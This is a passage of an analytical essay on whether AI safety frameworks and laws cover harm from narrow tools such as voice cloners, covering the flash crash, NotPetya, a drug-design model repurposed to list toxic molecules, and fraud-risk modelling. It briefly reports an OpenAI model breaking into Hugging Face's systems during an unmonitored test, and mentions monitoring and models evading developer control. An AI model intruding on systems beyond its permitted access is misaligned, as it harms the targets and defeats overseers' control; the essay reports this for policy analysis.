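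A simplified model shows how strong this feedback could be. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, B the volume from unrelated trading, and m the number of times fast traders resell each contract within that minute. Then

s(next minute) = 0.09 × [B + (1 + m) × s]

If B is 20,000 and nobody resells, the program's sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute. If fast traders resell each contract five times, they settle at about 3,900. Above roughly ten resales per contract, the program's sales grow every minute until something interrupts them.

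The E-Mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27 p.m. Offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $58 million. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had also stopped trading. Some orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

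The crash wiped out $1 trillion in market value, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), but that number greatly overstates the lasting harm. Most of the value was back within 20 minutes. About 2 billion shares traded in that time, over 98% of them within 10% of their earlier price, so fewer than about 40 million sold at worse prices. The exchanges cancelled some of those sales, and in the trades that stood, the money sellers lost went to buyers.

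The programs were superhuman only in speed. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same fund combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and it needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes this time. A human broker would probably have slowed down when the price collapsed, so the program's narrowness was part of the problem. People chose to sell, selected the program and gave it access to the market, but nobody at the fund is known to have wanted a crash.

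### Who or what caused the crash?

Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not start the fall but made it worse. When a price was about to move, these traders often took the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could, which sped up the move. The study agrees with the regulators' report, but the two are not independent because the report drew on an early version of the analysis.

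In 2015, the US government blamed a different trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. He had placed huge sell orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept them. This illegal technique, called spoofing, makes it look as if many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and received a year of home detention in 2020, but his plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash.

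Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They examined E-Mini orders to the millisecond and found a large surplus of sell orders shortly before the crash, at prices far from the current one. That pattern was consistent with Sarao's spoofing, but on the days they studied, such surpluses had almost no effect on later prices. In their simulation, a large sale in an unsettled market caused a crash, much as the regulators had described. They could not rule out that other firms' programs had reacted to Sarao's orders, because those programs are secret.

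Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit."

If several causes had to coincide, the selling program was not responsible for the whole effect. The same program might have done little on a calm day. How much it added therefore depended on the state of the market, just as a cloned voice adds little to a scam against a company that always calls back to verify requests.

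### A list of poisons

The third case involved a narrow AI model and caused no harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a model to propose new drug molecules. The model normally penalized molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's researchers changed it to favor toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than those agents.

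The model was superhuman in speed, since no chemist could propose and score almost two molecules a second. It is unknown whether it was also superhuman in skill. The company predicted the molecules' toxicity but did not make or test them, and such predictions may be least reliable for molecules unlike any that chemists have studied.

To turn a list of candidates into a weapon, someone would still have to find out which predictions were right, obtain materials, make a substance without being poisoned or caught, and find a way to use it. A laboratory that tested one candidate a week would need about 770 years to get through the list. The model made it almost effortless to generate candidates, but the later steps remained as hard as before.

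von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. His point resembles the comparison between a cloned voice and a thief's best alternative. An attacker able to make a new agent could probably make a known one, so a new molecule adds danger only if it offers something the old ones don't. The experiment didn't test that.

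The experiment is still a reason for caution, because it took so little to turn a useful model into a harmful one. The company already had the model, the data and the expertise, and its researchers had never thought about this kind of misuse. King’s College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. Ekins, one of the researchers, recommended in later slides controlling access to such models, keeping a human in the loop and training scientists to recognise misuse. He also asked whether the work should have been done at all.

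Specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, raise a similar problem. Making what they design also takes a laboratory and practical skill, so they would probably help a trained team more than a beginner. But the possible harm is greater because an infectious agent, unlike a chemical, can spread from person to person after a single release.

### What made the harm large?

The table compares these cases with live voice cloning.

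| | NotPetya | Flash crash | Drug-design model | Live voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | In preparing a voice, but not in conversation |
| Superhuman skill | No | No | Unknown | Not shown |
| Who supplied the goal | Military officers | A fund that wanted to sell | Researchers | A criminal |
| Who supplied the access | Officers who hacked accounting software | The fund and other trading firms | The company that owned the model | A criminal with a telephone |
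| Steps left for people | Almost none after release | None once trading began | Everything after the list | Conversation, payment and cash-out |
| Harm | Billions of dollars | Large but brief fall in prices | None | Tens of millions of dollars in some thefts, part of it due to the clone |

Superhuman skill and intent don't explain why some of the three cases caused more harm than others. NotPetya did great damage with tools that others had built, much of it to companies outside Ukraine that the attackers may not have meant to hit. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a narrow capability does large harm when many systems share a weakness, the other steps needed to cause harm are already in place, and the effect spreads faster than people can correct it.

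**Many systems share one weakness.** Thousands of organisations used the same accounting software, and their computers accepted the same kinds of password. In the flash crash, many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a sharp price move, so buyers left the market at the same time.

Impersonation meets this condition only in part. People almost everywhere accept a familiar voice as proof of identity, but they know different voices and follow different payment rules. A clone of one chief executive's voice may work on anyone at that company but is useless at another. Deceiving one employee also doesn't automatically deceive others, whereas each computer that NotPetya infected could infect more. The condition would hold more fully if banks let customers access their accounts by voice alone, because one program could then attack many accounts without persuading anyone.

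**The other steps are already in place.** The people who wrote NotPetya had finished their work before its release, and the program then spread through the victims' networks. The trading programs already had permission to buy and sell. The drug-design model had no such steps in place, which is the main reason its list harmed nobody.

A voice cloner falls between these extremes. It removes one obstacle to each theft, and criminals can rent telephone numbers and pay others to launder the money. But they still need a new target, story and conversation every time.

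**The effect spreads faster than people can correct it.** Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next. In the flash crash, an automatic pause was fast enough to stop the chain of failures, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. No one could undo NotPetya's damage that way, and Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers over ten days.

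Delay matters much more when harm spreads by itself. Suppose that malware starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. After T minutes there are

2^(T/10)

infected machines, or 64 after one hour and about 262,000 after three. A fraudster who makes 12 calls an hour and succeeds with 1% of them completes 0.12 thefts in one hour and 0.36 in three. Waiting two more hours to stop the malware multiplies the damage by about 4,000, but waiting two more hours to stop the caller only triples it. Hiring 50 more callers would raise the number of thefts, but it would still grow in a straight line.

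Victims can also limit the harm after a payment if they report it soon enough for a bank to freeze the money. Impersonation is hardest to correct in time when a single call leads to a very large payment and the thieves convert the money into cryptocurrency before anyone contacts the real boss.

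## Do present capability thresholds cover this kind of harm?

A capability threshold has four parts: a named risk, a level of ability that would make the risk serious, a test for that ability, and a safeguard that applies once a model reaches the level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most of them set such thresholds.

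OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example involving the risk of cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the "Critical" level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

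Such safeguards can take substantial computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring checks all text its most capable models produce in training, which adds about 20% to the computing required. Developers therefore have a reason to reserve thresholds for the worst harms. A threshold also fails if the developer misjudges the ability it covers. Another OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

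### Two companies that leave fraud to other rules

The current published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The first version, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The reasons were Astra and the Hugging Face breach, which are unrelated to fraud.

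The 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Fraud with cloned voices is plausible and measurable, but far from severe in this sense. It is only partly new, since Chikli's group used a silicone mask to help take about €55 million. It also fits the last condition poorly, because banks can sometimes freeze the money, although stolen cryptocurrency is much harder to recover.

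OpenAI said it would still address the risk of persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of its products. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), saw this as a shift in approach. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for safeguards at the "High" level "super vague", so even a tracked risk might not get clearly defined protection.

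In another objection in the Fortune article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. This objection may matter more for narrow tools, because fine-tuning is one way to turn a general model into a specialist.

Restoring the persuasion category would do little about voice cloning. The category covered content that changes what people believe or do, while a voice converter only changes how a criminal's own words sound. A model that copied voices perfectly could still score as harmless on a test of persuasive writing.

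Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no fraud threshold either. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development or AI. "Catastrophic risk" in the policy means harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

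Anthropic prefers to keep its scaling policy to its most central measures instead of listing every obligation. It says catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, but it leaves the others to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do, and to its research on AI's effects on society. As a result, the company prohibits fraud but doesn't state a level of ability at which the safeguards against it must become stronger.

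A company's models can refuse to help with fraud even if its framework leaves fraud out. Of the six models that Heiding and Lermen asked for scam messages, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 complied least. Neither company had a fraud threshold, so the refusals must have come from ordinary training and usage rules.

### Two companies that come closer

Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, and its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations over the course of its interactions, and if extra harm "at severe scale" could reasonably follow. The company gives no figure for severe scale.

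Fraud could fit this definition if a chatbot talked thousands of people out of their savings. Live voice cloning fits less well, since the target talks to a criminal and may never talk to the model. The cloned voice does change the target's belief about who is calling, but a test of the model's own conversations would miss that.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests for manipulation. Researchers measure participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to a conversation with a model steered, explicitly or less so, towards changing their minds. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and look at what participants do. Unlike many experiments on AI scams, this design includes a comparison without AI. But it measures whether a model can change people's minds, which doesn't involve recognising a familiar voice.

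For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends the same security against model theft as for chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It decides against stricter security because harm from manipulation builds up more slowly and society can defend itself in other ways. Call-backs and payment delays help defend companies, but they protect households less. And the harm from a single large theft, like the one at Fideuram, doesn't build up slowly.

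The framework also has lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, where fraud would naturally fit. So far, Google DeepMind has set them only for weapons and misaligned AI, though it says it may add others. When Axios asked how the company was limiting manipulation, a representative said it was tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

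Meta is the only one of the four companies that names fraud. Its February 2025 framework listed large-scale fraud and scams as an outcome to prevent, and the April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps this under the label "Cyber 3", which covers large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams", including impersonation. Meta looks for AI that makes such schemes much cheaper or faster by automating steps such as choosing victims, writing messages, winning trust or moving money.

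Meta's approach resembles analyzing a fraud as a chain of steps. The company studies current scams, identifies the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove, and plans a test for each. It gives two examples of dangerous abilities: laundering money through many accounts with little human help, and running tens of thousands of realistic online accounts. Both involve steps before or after the conversation with the victim, where a better voice would make little difference.

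The fraud tests are much less specific than Meta's tests for hacking. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with up to ten attempts at each, it must take harder ones, and Meta won't deploy it in the meantime. Under the framework, there will also be tests and thresholds for fraud, but it gives no numbers for them.

The fraud outcome also may not meet Meta's conditions for including a risk. The harm must be plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says harms that "unfold gradually" or can be partly remedied may fail these conditions, and most fraud losses build up one victim at a time. Meta doesn't explain why it includes fraud anyway.

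Meta counts an outcome as "net new" if nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A stand-alone voice cloner is an existing tool and isn't general-purpose, so whatever criminals can already do with it is part of Meta's baseline. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, which would have no modern voice cloners. The same theft using a cloned voice could therefore count as new harm under Google DeepMind's baseline but not under Meta's.

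In April 2026, Meta also lowered its standard for crossing a threshold. The main standard had been that a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario, meaning it would be the essential factor. Now the model only has to "substantially contribute", or be a material factor. This makes a large difference for fraud. If a clone accounts for only 25% of a scheme's successes because the thieves had a good alternative, the model is hardly essential but could still be material.

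The consequences of crossing a threshold became milder at the same time. Under its earlier framework, Meta would stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. The new version replaces "stop" with "develop with mitigations", although Meta must still reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it proceeds.

Some criticism of Meta concerns fraud that doesn't depend on its most advanced models. In February 2026, the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in Congress, wrote to Meta's chief executive about scams on the company's platforms. The letter cites Reuters reporting that Meta had estimated it probably earned $16 billion, or 10% of its 2024 revenue, from scams and other advertisements that break its rules. The figure doesn't measure victims' losses, and not all of it comes from scams, but it suggests that stricter control of advertising could prevent more fraud than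 a threshold for new models.

| Company | Closest threshold | Main reason for the choice | Would a stand-alone voice cloner count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None since April 2025 | Tracks only severe, new and immediate or irreversible harm | No |
| Anthropic | None | Keeps the policy to the gravest risks | No |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation, exploratory | Manipulation could cause severe harm, but slowly | No, because the framework covers models with "significant generality" |
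| Meta | Large-scale fraud, extortion and scams | Starts from outcomes and looks for AI that would enable them | No, because the framework covers general-purpose models |

### What the laws count

Company frameworks like these were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The laws now also influence what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 outside its scaling policy.

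SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk but leaves the choice of thresholds and tests to the companies. The risk is that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

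- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item expressly includes theft by false pretences, which is what CEO fraud usually is. But this item, too, covers only what a model does without human oversight. A criminal who speaks through a voice converter decides everything the victim hears, so the model is supervised and the theft falls outside the definition, regardless of the amount.

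An AI system that chose victims, called them and moved the money by itself would come closer to being covered. In an experiment by Fang, Bowman and Kang, software completed bank transfers while talking to a person who played the victim. The law is less clear when a person supervises only a little. If software makes 10,000 calls a day and a criminal checks only how much money comes in, a court might have to decide whether that supervision is meaningful.

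New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original text covered harms that caused at least $1 billion in damage or killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Unless weapons were involved, the harm counted only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention and its conduct would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. A voice cloner under a criminal's control falls outside both states' rules because a person is directing it.

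The European rules may come closer to covering this kind of harm. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess. It describes this risk as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A bank chairman who can order a €95 million payment might be one of those decision-makers. But the code mainly addresses threats to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and this part of it applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. Meta, the only one of the four companies with a fraud threshold, declined to sign the code.

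Other parts of the AI Act apply to AI systems regardless of their size or breadth. The act bans AI systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice to scam someone. The act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. These rules cover the harm directly, but a labelling duty is unlikely to deter someone who is already committing fraud.

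### Where would the known losses fall?

The table compares three sums from earlier sections with the severity lines. It takes "hundreds of billions" to mean at least $200 billion.

| Severity line | New York scheme: $129 million | 2025 complaints that mention AI: $893 million | All online crime reported to the FBI in 2025: $20.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in a single incident (California, New York) | 13% of the line, even if the whole scheme is one incident | Below the line, and spread over 22,364 complaints | Above the line in total, but spread over about a million complaints |
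| Hundreds of billions of dollars (OpenAI) | 0.06% of the line | 0.4% | 10% |
| "Significant financial loss" (Meta) | No figure to compare | No figure to compare | No figure to compare |
| "Severe scale" (Google DeepMind) | No figure to compare | No figure to compare | No figure to compare |
| Destabilisation of global systems (Anthropic) | Far below | Far below | Probably below |

If each theft counts as a separate incident, many small losses could never cross the $1 billion threshold. The mean loss in complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, so 25,000 victims would together lose $1 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. This would be true even if the yearly total grew to $100 billion.

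Much therefore depends on what counts as one incident, which SB 53 doesn't define. The companies listed in the New York case lost an average of $5.3 million each. If a court treated everything one group stole as a single incident, the group would have to rob about 189 such companies to reach $1 billion, about eight times the estimated number that paid. A single theft can also exceed $1 billion, as the October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance did, but people directed that attack, so it would fail the test of human oversight.

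OpenAI's threshold has no stated requirement that the harm come from a single incident, so many small losses could in principle add up to it. Reported American losses would pass $200 billion in about ten years if they kept growing by 26% a year. Estimates that allow for unreported crime already pass that amount when two regions are combined. The Consumer Federation of America estimated American losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, and the United Nations estimated losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion for East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. The regions don't overlap, and the estimates total about $236 billion to $262 billion.

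That sum covers scams of every kind, and AI's share is unknown. The federation estimated AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about 3% of OpenAI's threshold. Losses that build up over a year across many countries would also probably not meet the condition that harm be immediate or irreversible. Fraud as a whole may cost as much as the disasters these frameworks try to prevent, but fraud that depends on a cloned voice does not.

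### Why a small voice model escapes

Before anyone asks how much harm a model could do, the rules ask whether it is the right kind of model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Meta uses the same number as one of its two criteria. For many neural networks, a common rule of thumb for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of pieces of data it processes in training. Suppose that a voice model has 500 million such values and learns from 20,000 hours of speech, about as much artificial speech as Zheng and colleagues generated for their converter. If the software divides each second of speech into 50 pieces, one pass through the recordings covers 3.6 billion pieces. A hundred passes take

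6 × (5 × 10⁸) × (3.6 × 10⁹) × 100 ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹

operations, which is about 90,000 times below the Californian limit. The assumptions are generous in places and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a factor of ten makes no difference here.

Compute limits exist because more computing tends to produce broader and stronger abilities, and because a developer can calculate how much a model will use before training ends. They work much less well for a single skill. Copying a voice takes far less computing than learning to write software, prove theorems and plan an attack, so even a tiny model can excel at it. A limit low enough to cover that model would also cover a vast number of harmless programs, including transcription software and tools for people who have lost their voices.

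Some thresholds also require a model to be general. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines take 10²³ operations of training compute as a sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose, but the model must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations.

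Google DeepMind's definition of a frontier model also requires "significant generality". Meta's other criterion, besides compute, is that a model is likely to be unusually capable in one of Meta's risk areas. A very good fraud tool might meet that criterion, but Meta applies both criteria only to "highly capable general-purpose" models that it is developing itself. Each company's framework covers only its own models, so none of them could bind a small firm that sells voice cloning for $5 a month.

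If a leading general model could hold a live conversation in anyone's voice, however, its developer would have to assess the whole model, including its ability to speak, under whichever rules applied to it. Such a model would also be more dangerous than a stand-alone voice cloner because it could generate the words as well as the voice, but the harm would then no longer come from a narrow capability.

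### The case for leaving scams to other rules

The companies and legislators have a reasonable defence. They wrote these rules for disasters that society might not recover from, and a rule that tried to cover every crime involving AI would make it harder to concentrate on those. A simple calculation supports them. A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits expected harm, meaning probability multiplied by severity. If an AI-caused disaster would cost $200 billion, its expected cost is

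probability per year × $200 billion

and a yearly chance of about 0.45% is enough to equal the $893 million lost in all complaints that mention AI. Compared with the $42 million closest to live impersonation, a chance of 0.02%, or one in about 5,000, would do. Anyone who thinks a disaster is more likely than that has a reason to spend scarce testing time on weapons and cyberattacks first. The comparison leaves out deaths, which would strengthen the case further. On the other hand, the fraud losses are happening every year, while nobody knows the probability of the disaster.

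Other laws already cover the fraud itself, and they don't depend on measuring how good the software is. Posing as a chief executive to obtain money is a crime whether the impostor uses a cloned voice, a mask or just their own voice. The New York defendants face charges even though no capability threshold applied to their software. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. British banks must refund many victims, however the thief deceived them.

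A threshold might also achieve little where the ability is already for sale. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. By that reasoning, one more voice cloner adds almost no risk, because a criminal refused by one service can subscribe to another. The reasoning is sound for each company, but if every company relies on it, nobody restricts the ability.

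The other laws have gaps too. Criminal prosecution usually comes after the money is gone, often against people in another country, and deceived bank customers have less protection in the United States than in Britain. Coverage is weakest for the company that makes the voice cloner, because fraud law punishes people who knowingly take part and banking rules apply to banks. A company that lets anyone upload a stranger's voice without checking for consent may therefore break no rule on frontier AI and bear none of the victim's loss. A duty to obtain the speaker's consent would apply to that company whatever the size of its model, without proof that a billion-dollar theft was possible.

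## What should an evaluation of a narrow capability measure?

In the identity test by Barrington and colleagues, the typical listener took 83% of voice clones for the real speaker. Such scores are useful for comparing voice cloners, but nobody can convert them into an amount of money stolen. Two groups using the same cloner could steal very different amounts if only one had rich targets and an experienced launderer. A group could also steal less each year with the same cloner as more companies learned to call back before paying.

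Capability thresholds depend on scores of this kind, so setting a threshold for a voice cloner requires estimating how much harm a given score would lead to.

### Limits on harm

A risk threshold limits the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. A fraud threshold might require that a new model have less than a 5% chance of adding more than $1 billion to yearly losses.

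Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on acceptable risk mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could lead to the harm. The capability threshold would be the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit, and the developer would test for it as before. The researchers found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

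If regulators measure the harm from both hacking and fraud in dollars, they can see whether they are spending more effort on the smaller problem. Setting the limit on acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to test a profitable model and then decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

The limit should apply to the absolute amount of added harm, because a percentage can mislead. As the paper points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Based on the FBI's 2025 figures, doubling the losses from "distress" scams that mention AI would add about $5 million, while a 1% rise in investment fraud losses would add $86 million.

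The main difficulty is that the risks of advanced AI are extremely hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that no assessor can steer the overall estimate. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

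Fraud is an easier case in one respect, because it happens every day and the police count some of it. But the paper's argument for holding developers to risk thresholds is strongest where a single event does large-scale harm, and a single fraud seldom does.

### A model of cybercrime with and without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to provide the missing estimates. It starts with nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. In the one closest to CEO fraud, an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 researches a small company or regional bank, uses phishing to get into a mailbox, and changes the account details on a genuine invoice.

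The researchers estimated each scenario's yearly harm by multiplying the same four factors that give yearly fraud losses: attackers, attempts, success rate and average loss. They estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step of the attack, since every step has to succeed.

The next task was to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, using police figures, security companies' reports and past cases. One expert reviewed each baseline. Much of the data was two or three years old, which helped because few criminals were using AI then.

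Murray and colleagues then needed a measurable indicator of an AI system's capability. They considered more than 20 sets of test problems and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real security flaws that a model has to find, exploit or repair. Neither tests whether a model can deceive a person, so for the phishing scenario they had to assume that skill at hacking problems gives some indication of skill at writing to victims.

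To link test scores to crime, the researchers asked experts questions such as how likely an attacker would be to complete a certain step with the help of an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, including phishing, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary experts, and a human expert then looked for implausible answers.

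Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the range an expert had given and multiplied the values together, producing a spread of possible yearly losses.

Murray and colleagues divide the uplift from AI into three kinds:

- Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it.
- Volume uplift is the yearly number of attempts by all attackers with AI, divided by the number without it.
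- Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so the researchers compared scenarios with small and large targets.

AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. The simulated experts mentioned that AI helps attackers personalise emails and collect information about targets. Phishing was also one of the two scenarios in which the number of attempts grew most. But attempts per attacker were not the main reason for the increase in estimated harm in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts expected attackers to run short of infrastructure or attract police attention.

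The researchers found no clear target uplift for ransomware. AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but hardly increased the number targeting large ones. They did not make this comparison for phishing, although the choice of target matters a great deal in fraud, as it did at Fideuram.

### How far to trust the phishing result

In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a loss, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The phishing estimate could therefore be much too low, but no human panel has checked it.

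The simulated experts also handled rare, very large losses badly. In two scenarios, the estimated harm fell when attackers used AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Suppose 99 out of 100 thefts bring in $100,000 each and the other brings in $25 million, for a mean of about $349,000. An estimator who forgets the rare case puts the mean at $100,000, so losses seem to have fallen by 71% although nothing has changed.

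The phishing result also doesn't fit easily with the FBI's figures, which show reported BEC losses rising by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, while chatbots were spreading quickly. The model covers amateurs attacking smaller targets and assumes that all of them make full use of AI while defences stay the same, so the FBI's figures don't refute it. But the mismatch suggests that one of those assumptions, or the estimate itself, is far from reality. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

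Even a perfect estimate for this scenario would reveal little about voice cloning, because the attacker changes an invoice and doesn't need to imitate anyone's voice.

### Phishing as a network of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible way of combining evidence, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each circle, or node, stands for something uncertain, such as how well an email filter works. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the others.

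The paper uses phishing as its example. It divides AI's possible contribution into realistic content, better choice and study of targets, automation, and a larger number of attacks, and lists evidence that could inform each part. The nodes in its diagram include an AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering, and the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper doesn't calculate a risk from the diagram.

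A much smaller network with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose that 20% of phishing emails are convincing and the rest are crude. The filter lets through half of the convincing emails and a fifth of the crude ones. Employees open half of the convincing emails they receive and a tenth of the crude ones. The chance that a phishing email reaches an employee who opens it is

(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.066

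or 6.6%. If AI makes 80% of the emails convincing, the chance rises to 20.4%. If defenders then install a filter that lets through only a tenth of the convincing emails, it falls to 4.4%, which is lower than before the attackers had AI. Such a filter may be realistic. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms.

The network can also be used to reason from an outcome back to its likely cause. With the original numbers, convincing emails make up a fifth of those sent but 76% (0.05 / 0.066) of those opened. In the same way, an investigator could estimate the probability that a successful theft involved a cloned voice from how often thieves use clones and how often they succeed with and without them.

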